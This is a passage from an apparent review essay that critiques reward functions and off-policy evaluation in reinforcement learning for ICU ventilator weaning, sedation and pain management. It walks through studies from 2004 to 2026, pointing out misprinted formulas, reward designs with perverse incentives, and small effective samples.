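| Random 3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 34.9 | 54.1 | 17.2 |

Agreement on ventilation is either nearly total or below 50%, possibly because of the relative sizes of C₄ and C₆. As printed, the formula adds C₆ for each step a patient stays on the ventilator and C₄ for each step off it. C₆ is at least as large as C₄ in the two rows with near-total agreement, while C₄ is larger by 0.08 to 0.17 per step in the three random rows. A policy trained on those random weights earns more reward by extubating any patient who meets the oxygenation criteria, so it disagrees with clinicians for as long as they keep such a patient on the ventilator.

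With equal weights, the agent never earns more for changing a patient's ventilator status than for leaving it unchanged, provided the patient meets the criteria and the vital-sign terms stay the same. It earns 1/7 per step for keeping a ventilated patient on the ventilator and no more than that for taking the patient off. For a patient already off, it earns 1/7 for keeping them off and loses 1/7 for putting them back on.

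This reading is an inference from five cases. C₂, the weight on sharp changes in vital signs, separates the good rows from the bad ones just as well, although it has no direct link to the ventilator.

The table also suggests that the program probably added C₆, as printed, although Yu and colleagues call it a cost for each additional hour on the ventilator. If the program had subtracted C₆, the reward for a step off the ventilator would have exceeded the reward for a step on it by C₄ + C₆. That difference is 0.40 for the inferred weights, 0.29 for equal weights and 0.25 to 0.28 for the random ones. It is hard to believe that the two policies with the largest differences would almost always agree with the doctors while policies with slightly smaller ones disagreed at most steps.

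If so, the inferred C₆ of 0.28 means nearly the opposite of what Yu and colleagues concluded. They took it as a sign that doctors give high priority to the cost of ventilator time. As printed, it is a reward for keeping patients on the ventilator, and we would expect it to be large because ventilated patients in the records stayed ventilated at almost every step.

One result does not fit, however. Under the inferred weights, putting an extubated patient back on the ventilator carries a single penalty of 0.02, then raises the reward from 0.12 to 0.28 per step. Reintubation yields more total reward within two steps, so the best policy would reintubate everyone and disagree with the doctors whenever a patient was off the ventilator. Only a discount factor below about 0.47 would remove that incentive, which would be a strange choice for ten-minute steps. More likely, the program learned very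 little about reintubation. Each round of training used 10,000 steps, and with two changes of ventilator status per stay, only about 20 of those steps would show a patient going onto the ventilator.

### Different weights, nearly the same policy

The inferred weights did better than equal weights by 0.4 percentage points overall. On ventilation the gap is 0.1 points, or about one ten-minute step per test admission. Yet the inferred C₆ is twice the equal weight, and the inferred C₇ is a seventh of it. Yu and colleagues were surprised that the weights differed so much.

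Many rewards make the same decisions look best, a standard difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning known as non-identifiability. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. In the earlier example with a penalty of R for reintubation, extubating now was better whenever R was below 480, so a doctor who extubates that patient shows only that her R is below 480. It could be 10 or 400. Only close decisions narrow the range. The Boltzmann model provides a little more information because it predicts more mistakes when the options are close in value, but that information depends on having the right α.

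The inferred weights imply implausible trade-offs. If C₆ were the penalty for each ten-minute step on the ventilator, a reintubation, with a penalty of 0.02, would be as bad as 43 seconds of ventilation. If C₆ were applied once an hour, as the paper's text describes, a reintubation would be as bad as about four minutes of ventilation. The bonus for coming off the ventilator (C₃, at 0.18) is also nine times the penalty for going back on.

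The small penalties may have a technical cause. The three lowest inferred weights, C₂, C₅ and C₇, belong to the three terms that the formula subtracts. The printed posterior omits the denominators of the Boltzmann model, although these change with the weights. A program with the same omission would favor weights that made Q-values large, whether or not the doctors had picked the best action, and would push the subtracted terms towards zero. The omission may be only a slip in the text, because the printed algorithm uses P(O | R), which includes the denominators. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since it would occur 1 time in 35 if the order of the weights were random.

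Yu and colleagues also conclude that doctors pay more attention to physiological stability than to FiO2, PEEP and SpO2, because age, heart rate and breathing rate had the most influence on the policy with inferred weights. But the same three measurements also had the most influence on the policy with equal weights, which the team had chosen without looking at any doctors' decisions. The ranking therefore can't be evidence of what the inferred weights captured about doctors.

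### What agreement is worth

The rule of continuing each patient's current ventilator status easily beat the 2017 policy on agreement with doctors, and it would probably have done about as well as the inferred policy. In an average test stay of 1,065 steps, the rule would agree with the doctors on 99.8% of steps if the status changed twice, and on 99.6% if it changed four times, as it would with a single reintubation. Because the state included ventilator status, a policy could reach 99.7% agreement without ever recommending an extubation. Yu and colleagues do not report how many extubations their policy recommended or when.

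Agreement on sedation may have been so much lower because the state did not include the current sedative dose, so the policy could not simply continue it. The method aims to learn from good doctors, but the inferred policy agreed least with the sedation decisions in stays that Yu and colleagues counted as "expert", those in which the patient needed only one intubation and passed the breathing trials. It matched 44.5% of decisions in those stays, 48.5% after a single intubation with failed trials and 63.4% in patients intubated more than once. Yu and colleagues suggest that non-experts' rewards are easier to infer because they lie further from the true ones. A simpler explanation is that patients with several intubations stay longer and supply much of the data. For the group figures to average 54.2%, between 38% and 52% of the test steps must have come from these patients.

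A failed breathing trial does not show that the doctor made a mistake, either, since some patients fail because they are very ill.

The paper concludes that the inferred policy outperformed the others on vital signs and reintubations, but it reports results only for agreement with the doctors, the speed of learning and the influence of each measurement. Agreement does not show that a policy would improve outcomes, because a policy that copied the doctors perfectly would lead to the same delays and failed extubations.

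### Adding imitation to the reward

In 2020, Yu and colleagues (Chao Yu with two new co-authors) put imitation directly into the learning. They worried that a policy trained only to collect reward could stray far from clinical practice and harm patients. Their method, supervised actor-critic, trains one neural network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate their Q-values (the critic). The actor adjusts its choices to increase

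J = (1 − ε) × J_RL − ε × J_SL

where J_RL is the expected reward and J_SL measures the difference between the actor's choices and the doctors'. With ε = 0 the method is an ordinary actor-critic, and with ε = 1 it is pure imitation.

The reward was the one from 2017 and 2019, but the paper gives neither its seven weights nor the value of ε. In effect ε is an eighth weight, which sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify departing from the doctors' decisions. Because of ε, the overall size of the other seven weights also matters, since multiplying them all by ten would make imitation count a tenth as much relative to the reward.

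The team trained separate models for ventilation and sedation. Imitation barely changed how often the ventilation model matched the doctors' decisions (99.55% with it and 99.48% without), but it cut the training needed to reach 99% agreement from 60 rounds to 20.

Imitation had a larger effect on sedation, where it lowered the mean squared error between recommended and actual dose levels from 3.10 to 2.49. The reported accuracy is 41.5% for both versions, but that cannot be right for the version without imitation, which scored 34%, 35% and 41% in the three groups that make up the test set. With imitation, the figures were 37%, 38% and 47%. Both versions were less accurate than the 2019 study, which reported 54%.

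These results show that training a program to copy doctors brings its decisions somewhat closer to theirs. Yu and colleagues treat this closeness as a sign of better treatment, but they report no estimate of patients' outcomes under either policy. A useful test would have varied ε and examined the cases in which the reward favored a different action from the one the doctors chose.

### Mistakes, missing information and inferred limits

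Researchers do not seem to have repeated the weaning experiment since. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) still cites the 2019 study as its example of inverse reinforcement learning for weaning. Later work has instead examined the method's central assumption that clinicians' behavior "encodes a coherent reward", in the words of *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study.

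That assumption is doubtful for weaning. Some of the long delays that Pham and colleagues found were presumably justified, but others probably came from heavy sedation or a busy unit. Inverse reinforcement learning would count all of them as evidence that doctors valued ventilation.

The records may also lack something the doctors knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, researchers using the usual methods may conclude that B is better and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The paper lists the 2019 ventilation study among the kinds of analysis exposed to this problem. In weaning, the missing information could be a patient's muscle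 weakness.

To estimate how much information is missing, Benac and colleagues first infer one reward for all patients, then find the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that makes the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. They tested this on the treatment of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV. The shared reward explained 63% of decisions when the program had all 14 recorded clinical variables and 55% when it had only the time. Individual adjustments raised both figures to about 90%, but the average adjustment was larger with only the time (13.7) than with all the variables (5.6). The method assumes that the doctors were close to optimal, so it would also attribute their mistakes to missing information.

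Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, assume nearly the opposite of Benac and colleagues. They infer a reward from intensive-care records, remove the stays in which treatment differed most from what other doctors did, and infer the reward again. The benefit of removing these stays varied by disease, and the effects differed between demographic groups. If a doctor keeps a patient on the ventilator when most would extubate, Bovenzi and colleagues would tend to count it as an error, while Benac and colleagues would suspect a reason missing from the chart, and we can't tell which is right from the records alone.

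Other researchers have tried to infer different things. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* learns from comparisons between patients' whole courses of treatment, so it doesn't have to assume that every recorded decision was good. *Inferring Relative Consequences of Mechanical Ventilation from Observational Data Using Game-Based Comparisons* (2025) ranks types of ventilated breath by their consequences for the lungs. The ranking is meant as groundwork for reinforcement learning, and it concerns harm to the patient rather than doctors' priorities.

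Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, used an existing reward and inferred limits on the policy's actions. They trained a model on doctors' records and conditioned it on unrealistically high rewards, which led it to generate some treatments that doctors would avoid. A second model learned to assign a high cost to the generated treatments and a low cost to the real ones. The final policy had to collect reward while keeping its total cost below a limit.

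Most of Fang and colleagues' experiments concern sepsis, but they also tested the method on PEEP and FiO2 settings in MIMIC-III. Its PEEP recommendations had a root-mean-square difference of 2.9 cmH2O from the doctors' settings, compared with 5.5 for the best of four standard methods, but it chose the doctors' exact combination of settings less often than three of the four. They did not report ventilator results for the same policy without the inferred limits, so the improvement on PEEP may have come from another part of the system. Under weighted importance sampling, their policy scored 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the best standard method and 1.01 for a simple baseline that always chose the highest settings.

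## 2019–2020: restricting rewards to policies that past records can test

The 2017 policy was sensitive to its seven reward weights, and the records could not reliably show which weights would give better care. In 2018, Jagannatha and colleagues examined the limits of off-policy evaluation for the same weaning task. Prasad and colleagues based a rule for designing rewards on those limits in 2019. To restrict rewards to those whose policies could be evaluated from the records, they called a set of weights "admissible" only if its best policy passed two tests. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) corrected some of the formulas and reported different results for ventilation.

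### Consistency and evaluability

The reward is again a weighted sum of components, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to 1. For each policy, the team estimates the average discounted total of each component over a stay. The policy's value is w·μ, where w is the vector of weights and μ is the vector of these totals. The totals for the doctors' policy are written μ₀.

The consistency test compares the two values. In the 2020 version it is

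1/C ≤ (w·μ₀) / (w·μ) ≤ C

For ventilation, the team set C at 1.8, so neither value could be more than 1.8 times the other. The 2019 formula, though described as symmetric, allowed the learned policy's value to range from about half the doctors' value to ten times it at the threshold used for ventilation.

The test compares scores, so a policy can pass even if it treats patients differently from the doctors. For example, it could extubate a day earlier and reintubate more often, as long as the gains and losses roughly cancel. Since μ belongs to the best policy for w, its value should be at least as high as the doctors', apart from estimation error. So in practice the test rejects any reward under which the doctors look far from optimal.

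This ratio makes sense only for positive values, but a reward made of penalties gives negative ones. Prasad and colleagues dealt with this in a toy example by adding a constant to the reward at every step, but they do not report what they did for ventilation. The choice of constant could decide whether a policy passes the test. If the doctors' value is −10 and the policy's is −5, raising both by 12 gives 2 and 7, which fails at C = 1.8, while raising both by 100 gives 90 and 95, which passes easily.

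The evaluability test concerns how certain the estimate is:

lower bound ≥ (1 − E) × (w·μ)

The true value should lie above the lower bound with high probability. The team calculates the bound by averaging the patients' importance-weighted returns and subtracting a margin, which grows with the differences between patients and shrinks as the number of patients rises. In 2020 they set E at 0.4 for ventilation, so a policy with an estimated value of 10 passed only if its lower bound was at least 6.

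The 2019 preprint reverses this inequality in both the definition and the algorithm. As printed, it would accept only rewards whose policies are hard to evaluate. The accompanying text gives the direction correctly, and the 2020 version corrects both formulas.

A reward may produce a policy that differs greatly from the average doctor's practice but can still be evaluated from past records, if doctors vary enough in what they do. When some doctors in a unit extubate early and others late, the records contain evidence about both habits. When they all extubate at about the same point, the records contain little evidence about any other timing.

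### Searching for the nearest acceptable weights

A designer starts by proposing weights, and the program looks for the closest ones that pass:

1. Learn the best policy for the current weights, after a small random change to them.
2. Estimate that policy's totals and lower bound from the records.
3. If it fails a test, turn the failure into a linear inequality that rules out those weights and others like them.
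4. Find the weights nearest to the designer's proposal that satisfy the inequality, and repeat.

The program returns the average of the weights from all rounds. That average may not pass the tests, because the set of accepted weights may not be convex when the policies and estimates are approximate. "Nearest" is also purely numerical, so moving 0.1 of weight onto reintubation counts the same as moving 0.1 onto vital signs, even if a clinician would judge the two changes differently.

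The team tested the search on a simulator of HIV treatment, where they knew the true reward. They started with weights of equal size on viral load, immune cells and drugs, with negative signs for viral load and drugs. After twenty rounds, the weights were −0.11, 0.57 and −0.32, while the true weights are printed as −0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two are close to the true values, but the third has the opposite sign. The team still describes it as a suitable penalty on drugs, so one of the printed signs may be wrong.

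### The three weaning terms

For ventilation the team used 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions, again only of patients whom the hospital successfully discharged. Steps were now hourly, and the program decided only whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. It learned by fitted Q-iteration with a discount factor of 0.9, which leaves a penalty one day ahead with 8% of its size. The reward had three components, each with its own weight:

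duration, while on: −min(0, tanh(0.1 × (D − 48)))

reintubation, while off: −1 if the patient is reintubated at any later time

instability, while off: −(share of measurements outside their normal range)

D is the number of hours on the ventilator, and tanh is a curve that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The text describes the duration term as a penalty for more than 48 hours of ventilation, but the printed formula instead gives a bonus before 48 hours (0.98 at 24 hours) and nothing from then on. Replacing "min" with "max" would produce the penalty described, which is zero until 48 hours, 0.76 at 58 hours and nearly 1 by the end of the third day.

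The 2020 version repeats the formula, but its discussion supports the text. There, Prasad and colleagues interpret a negative weight on this term as favouring longer ventilation, which is correct only if the term is a penalty. The program therefore more likely used "max", and the calculations below assume that it did.

The reintubation term depends on later events in the record. An hour off the ventilator on Monday earns −1 if the patient is reintubated on Wednesday. The program can make recommendations without this future data because it learns the average penalty for patients in similar states, which amounts to a predicted risk. The penalty also avoids the heavy discounting because it starts in the first hour after extubation.

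However, it has two odd effects. The penalty recurs every hour until the tube goes back in, so it totals 1.9 points for a patient who fails after two hours and 9.9 for one who fails after 48 hours. It also penalizes the decision to extubate for whatever the doctors did afterwards, even where the learned policy would have treated the patient differently.

The instability term contains another misprint, in both versions. It counts a measurement as abnormal if it is below the lower limit or *below* the upper limit, so a heart rate of 80 would count as abnormal and one of 150 as normal. The second comparison should presumably be "above". Even with this corrected, the term is small, because it averages over as many as 18 measurements, including ventilator settings. Although the two terms have equal weights, a dangerously low SpO2 on its own lowers the reward by only about 0.06 an hour, while an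 hour off the ventilator before a reintubation lowers it by 1.

### How many patients the estimates depend on

To check whether the search made policies easier to evaluate, the team calculated the effective sample size, which measures how many patients an importance-sampling estimate really depends on. If ρ is the weight of one patient,

effective sample size = (Σρ)² / Σρ²

The effective sample size is 100 for a hundred patients with equal weights, but only 1.3 for the three patients in the earlier example, whose weights are 4, 0.25 and 0.25.

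The weights in this table are in the order duration, reintubation, instability.

| Starting weights | Effective sample, 2019 | Adjusted weights, 2019 | Effective sample, 2020 | Adjusted weights, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 2.0 → 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 8 → 14 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Reintubation only | 24.6 → 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 304 → 352 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 |
| Instability only | 113.1 → 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 32 → 37 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 |
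| Equal | 79.9 → 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 16 → 33 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 |

The search raised the effective sample in all eight cases, but most of the figures remain low for a test set of 3,883 admissions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample should be at least 10% of the patients, which would be 388 here. Only the 2020 reintubation reward comes near that. The team had also shortened the test stays to about 20 steps each, and full stays would have given smaller effective samples.

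When the reward penalised only reintubation, the effective sample size before any adjustment was 24.6 in the 2019 version and 304 in the 2020 version, a larger difference than the search ever produced. The corrected inequality cannot explain this, because the starting policies do not depend on the admissibility tests. Both versions describe the same patients, data split and discount factor, and the team does not explain the change. It may be that small errors in the Q-values determine many of the policy's choices, because a patient who will not need reintubation earns zero under this reward whether on or off the ventilator. A rise from 113.1 to 119.1 means little when the two versions differ this much.

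The adjusted weights are also strange as clinical judgements. All three components are already penalties, so a negative weight turns one into a bonus. A designer who began in 2020 by penalising only instability would have ended up with a reward that adds 0.21 for every hour off the ventilator before a reintubation.

The weights that replaced the pure duration penalty hardly protect anyone from early extubation, although they look more sensible. For a patient who has been on the ventilator for three days, the 2019 weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05 give a penalty of about 0.81 for each further hour on the machine. The penalty for an hour off is at most 0.18, even if she is certain to need the tube again and all her measurements are abnormal. With discounting, the total penalty for leaving her off indefinitely is never more than 1.8, while the penalty for three more hours on the ventilator is 2.2.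 The best policy would thus never keep her on for three more hours, even if that turned a certain failure into a certain success. With the 2020 weights, the limit is five hours. Few doctors would have followed such a policy, so an effective sample of 13 or 14 is about what one would expect.

### Why late weaning passes the tests

In 2019 the team mapped all the accepted weights and found them clustered around a large penalty for instability off the ventilator. They noted that this favours conservative weaning. It does so because the instability and reintubation penalties both apply only while the patient is off the ventilator, so a policy that never extubates anyone scores zero on those two terms, the highest score they allow.

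Such a policy agrees with the doctors at almost every hour a patient spends on the ventilator, which helps it pass the evaluability test. The doctors also score well under the reward that produced it. If they ventilate a patient for five days, the instability term subtracts nothing from their score in that time. The duration term would subtract about 65 points before discounting. A policy that extubated at 48 hours would avoid nearly all of that penalty, and the difference in scores would count against consistency.

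In 2020 the cluster of weights moved to large negative values on duration, which reward every hour of ventilation beyond the second day. The preference for late weaning remained even though the weights, formulas and thresholds had changed. Prasad and colleagues said they expected a bias in this direction from past clinical behaviour. They presented the search as a way to start from a duration penalty and add some aversion to early extubation without simply rewarding long ventilation.

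### Building current practice into the goal

The same team writes that clinicians tend to underestimate patients' readiness for weaning, which lengthens stays and raises costs. Correcting that habit is one of the main reasons to want a weaning program, but tests that favour rewards under which late weaning is nearly ideal treat the habit as good care. The team suggests loosening the thresholds if the doctors seem badly biased, but the designer cannot tell from the records how biased they are.

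Failing an evaluability test is not evidence against a policy. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics of a well-known sepsis program by its developers, argues that where the program and the clinicians differ, little can be inferred from importance sampling, whichever of them was right. If doctors in Boston never extubated a certain kind of patient on the second day, a reward that favours doing so will tend to fail the test, even if extubating them then would have spared those patients three days of sedation.

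The argument for this restriction is that nobody should treat patients with a policy whose effects they cannot check. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to keep to treatments that doctors had tried and to policies resembling the doctors' own. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) wrote in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". In their sepsis experiment, which scored survival as +100 and death as −100, the doctors averaged 71.6. A policy that picked treatments at random scored 97.9, higher than any other policy they tested, but that estimate rested on an effective sample of 1.6 patients out of 2,297.

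Four policies learned by reinforcement learning had effective sample sizes between 1.7 and 19.3, compared with 64.1 for a policy that always gave the treatment most common among similar patients. That policy scored 74.1, but the middle half of its scores over 50 splits of the data ranged from 66.8 to 82.9, so even with its larger effective sample, it is uncertain whether it improved on the doctors' decisions. Policies that stay close to current practice are easier to test but have less room to improve on it.

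A larger effective sample doesn't remove bias. In the 2018 sepsis data, one weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone highest, because only patients who had received no treatment kept any weight, and they were the least likely to die. The 2017 weaning comparison had a similar weakness. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) makes a reasonable distinction: retrospective studies can rule out policies with poor support, but a high estimated return is not a clinical improvement.

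The evaluation method also affects which policies past records can test. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, predict what would happen to a patient by averaging what happened next to similar patients on similar settings. This avoids multiplying ratios over a whole stay, so it could make longer stays usable, but it still needs similar patients who received the treatment being evaluated.

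The case for testable policies is strong, but it supports limiting what a program may recommend without requiring a change in what counts as a good outcome. If a unit thinks an extra day of ventilation matters a great deal, the lack of evidence about early extubation is a reason not to recommend it, but the day still matters just as much. Changing the reward's weights hides this distinction because the new reward no longer measures what the unit originally cared about. Later studies that score one policy under several rewards make this loss easier to see.

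Matsson and colleagues restrict the policy directly, by setting how many of the most common treatments it can choose from. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, do something similar. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several treatments, and a separate model trained on patients' outcomes selects one. The number of proposals controls how far the policy can depart from the imitation model, and the reward does not change. They caution that the records may not contain enough evidence about every treatment selected, even though the proposals come from a model that imitates clinicians.

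## Rewards for sedation depth and blood pressure

The 2017 and 2019 weaning programs chose a sedative dose every ten minutes, but their reward did not score sedation. Engineers who had built sedation controllers for simulated patients began with a reward that scored only depth of sedation.

### Holding a simulated patient at a target

Moore, Sinzinger and colleagues (2004), in *Intelligent Control of Closed-Loop Sedation in Simulated ICU Patients*, trained a program to infuse propofol into a mathematical model of a 70 kg patient. Every ten seconds it chose one of six infusion rates. The measure of sedation was the bispectral index (BIS), a number computed from brain waves that runs from 100 in a fully awake person to 0 when the brain shows no electrical activity. The reward was

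r = −|measured BIS − target BIS|

The reward penalizes oversedation and undersedation equally for errors of the same size, and it does not penalize drug use. Clinicians set the target bispectral index (BIS), so the program only has to learn how to reach it. On three test schedules, its root-mean-square error was 4.1, 6.7 and 13.7 BIS points, compared with 4.9, 7.3 and 17.6 for a conventional controller.

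Propofol also widens blood vessels and so lowers arterial pressure, which this reward ignores. Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad (2015), in *Closed-loop control of anesthesia and mean arterial pressure using reinforcement learning*, combined the two errors into one number:

e = √(8 × BIS error² + pressure error²)

Both errors were percentages of their targets, 65 for BIS and 80 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. The team chose the weight of 8 by trial and error, and it made one BIS point count as much as about 3.5 mmHg. The reward was the fraction by which e had fallen since the previous step, six seconds earlier, or zero if it had not fallen.

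In 30 simulated patients, BIS stayed within 5 points of its target 90% of the time. The reward included blood pressure, but the program could not distinguish low pressure from high because its state contained only e and whether the patient was too awake or too deeply sedated. When the team lowered one patient's pressure by 10 mmHg, the program responded as it would to a larger sedation error. Average BIS fell from 68.2 to 66.9, indicating slightly deeper sedation, although less propofol would have helped the pressure. Raising the pressure by 10 mmHg had almost the same effect. In another test, the team fixed the pressure at either 40 mmHg, a dangerously low level, or 120 mmHg, and the median BIS error was 9.4% both times.

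### What the 2017 reward could do with a sedative

Prasad and colleagues took depth of sedation from the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from −5 (unarousable) to +4 (combative), but used it only to describe the patient's state. The reward did not include sedation depth, pain or drug dose, so a dose could affect the reward only by changing the patient's vital signs or time on the ventilator.

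Suppose a patient is in pain, with a heart rate of 115 and a breathing rate of 26. Both are within the Pennsylvania limits of 130 and 30, so relieving her pain adds almost nothing to the reward. An unarousable patient with normal vital signs gets the full reward. The guidelines behind the reward also set no limit on arterial pressure, so the reward doesn't penalize a dose that lowers the pressure dangerously unless another vital sign changes too.

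The reward could still have favored lighter sedation indirectly, if lighter doses led to extubation within the roughly 17 hours that the Q-values covered. This would require a higher reward for time off the ventilator than for time on it, which is doubtful for the formula as printed. If two doses lead to the same vital signs and the same time on the ventilator, they receive the same reward, and the program's choice between them depends on estimation error. That may be one reason the 2017 program and its 2019 successor matched doctors' sedation decisions much less often than their ventilation decisions.

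### Pain as a third of the reward

Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine*, did reward pain relief. They used 6,843 MIMIC-III admissions with at least one pain score and one intravenous dose of morphine. Each hour the program chose either no morphine or one of 13 dose ranges. Its reward was the average of three terms:

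- pain, which falls in a straight line from +1 for no pain to −1 for the worst possible pain (10 out of 10)
- heart rate, which is close to +1 between 60 and 100 beats per minute and close to −1 outside that range
- breathing rate, which does the same for 12 to 20 breaths per minute

Although the weights are equal, the reward can favor slowing the heart over relieving pain. Lowering a heart rate from 110 to 90 earns 0.67, as much as taking a patient from the worst possible pain to none, while one point less pain earns 0.07. Morphine slows breathing and can slow the heart, so the program could earn reward by giving it to any patient with fast breathing or a fast heart rate, even when the cause is infection or failing lungs, as it often is in intensive care. The reward does discourage large overdoses, since slowing a patient's breathing from 16 to 8 breaths a minute loses as much reward as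 a rise of about nine points in pain, but it has no separate penalty for smaller doses.

Physicians gave morphine in 5.8% of hours. The program recommended it in 99% of those hours, but a policy of giving morphine every hour would have scored 100%. The program also recommended more continuous dosing than the physicians gave. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues point to earlier studies in which continuous dosing relieved pain at least as well as separate doses, without more acute side effects. The reward could have produced this pattern even if those studies were wrong. The state, as described, also leaves out earlier morphine doses. Half of a dose is still in the body after three to four hours, so the program had little basis for spacing doses. The team called the work an illustrative example and suggested a reward that covers more treatment goals.

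### 2021: target ranges and a dose penalty

Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought depth of sedation and arterial pressure into a reward learned from records. They used 1,757 patients from MIMIC-IV, all of whom survived, and let the program choose any hourly dose of propofol and of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. They measured sedation on the Riker Sedation-Agitation Scale (SAS), on which 1 is unarousable, 4 is calm and cooperative, and 7 is dangerously agitated. The target ranges were 3 to 4 for SAS and 65 to 85 mmHg for mean arterial pressure (MAP). With σ again the curve that rises from 0 to 1, the printed reward is

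pressure term = 2σ(MAP − 65) − 2σ(MAP − 85) − 1

sedation term = 2σ(SAS − 3) − 2σ(SAS − 4) − 1

reward = sedation term + pressure term − 0.02 × dose, if the patient is closer to the target ranges than an hour ago; otherwise 0

Only the pressure term is close to 1 inside its range, although the text describes both terms that way. The SAS range is one point wide, too narrow for the curve to get close to 1 before it falls, and the sedation term as printed never gets above −0.51. The sedation term differs by only 0.40 between a calm patient and a dangerously agitated one, while the pressure term differs by 2 between a normal pressure and a low one. Blood pressure therefore counts about five times as much as sedation, although the formula weights them equally.

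A stepped reward, which gives the maximum reward anywhere in the range, would avoid this. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) describes one for propofol during surgery, designed with anesthesiologists to keep brief abnormal readings from distorting the policy.

The rule of giving zero when the patient has not improved comes from the 2015 simulation study. There the reward could never be negative, so zero was the worst result. In the 2021 reward zero is often better than the alternative. These are the printed rewards for a patient with a SAS score of 4, before the dose penalty:

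| What happens to arterial pressure in an hour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rises from 50 to 60 mmHg | −1.52 |
| Rises from 60 to 75 mmHg | +0.46 |
| Stays at 75 mmHg | 0 |
| Falls from 75 to 55 mmHg | 0 |

As printed, the formula gives a smaller reward for a partial recovery from dangerously low blood pressure than for a fall into it. If the sedation term reached 1, as the text describes, the two rewards would be about equal. The printed error is also signed, so a rise in pressure from 90 to 100 counts as an improvement. The program may well have used absolute distances and a different sedation curve.

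The team chose a discount factor of 0.001 because it performed best on validation data. A reward one hour ahead keeps a thousandth of its value, so the program in effect chose each dose for the next reward alone. Delayed extubation or slow waking after days of propofol could not affect its choices.

On the 351 test patients, the paper reports these results:

| | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
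| Time outside the SAS range | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Time outside the pressure range | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Mean SAS | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 75.0 | 85.3 |
| Mean propofol dose (unit not stated) | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| Mean fentanyl dose (unit not stated) | 15.9 | 15.1 |

The learned policy gave 57% less propofol and 5% more fentanyl. If the penalty applied to the sum of the two doses in these units, it was 0.79 an hour at the clinicians' average doses, more than the 0.46 reward for bringing a patient's blood pressure back into range. The penalty alone could then explain much of the cut in propofol.

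The apparent improvement in control is weak evidence for the learned policy. The policy's results appear to come from a neural network that Eghbali and colleagues used to predict each patient's next state, while the clinicians' results are real measurements. Predictions vary less than patients do, and the standard deviation of SAS was 0.07 under the learned policy and 1.04 under the clinicians. A network that predicted the clinicians' average of 3.47 for everyone would keep every patient in range all the time, whatever doses the policy chose. The predictions also show slightly deeper sedation with less than half the propofol the clinicians gave, which makes it doubtful that the network had learned what propofol does.

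The clinicians may not have been aiming for these ranges either. Their patients' average blood pressure was just above the upper limit of 85, and few doctors would give a patient more propofol because her pressure was 90.

### Delirium as the whole reward

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, based the reward on whether delirium occurred instead of on a target range. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that depresses breathing less than propofol does. The study used data from 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul, and nearly all the patients were on a ventilator when they first received the drug. The model chose a dose every six hours. The reward was −1 if delirium occurred, +1 at the end of the record if it never did, and 0 at all other steps, with a discount factor of 0.99.

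This reward does not score depth of sedation. Instead, the team selected patients whose target RASS score was between −2 and 0 (light sedation) and ended the record if prolonged deep sedation began. If the patient had no delirium, a record that ended this way would earn the same +1 as one that ended with discharge from intensive care. Pain and agitation do not lower the reward unless they lead to a diagnosis of delirium.

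The learned policy recommended roughly half the dose that patients received, averaging 0.117 micrograms per kilogram per hour instead of 0.236 for those who developed delirium, and 0.090 instead of 0.153 for the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that lower doses might be enough to prevent delirium. But the same result could appear if doctors gave more of the drug to patients who were already becoming agitated, because high doses would then be associated with delirium without causing it.

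The two off-policy evaluation methods disagree about whether the learned policy is better than the clinicians' policy. Fitted Q evaluation estimated the learned policy's value at 0.390 and the clinicians' at −0.051. Weighted importance sampling estimated them at −0.475 and 0.283, but its estimate for the learned policy rests on an effective sample of about 3 admissions. The clinicians' value can be checked against their patients' recorded outcomes. About 68% of admissions had no delirium, which with discounting fits a value near 0.28. Fitted Q evaluation's result for the learned policy deserves little confidence, because the method underestimated the clinicians' value by about 0.33 and ranked random dosing (0.137) above the clinicians.

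Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample is too small, and they propose adding an intermediate reward based on RASS.

### Pain with and without survival

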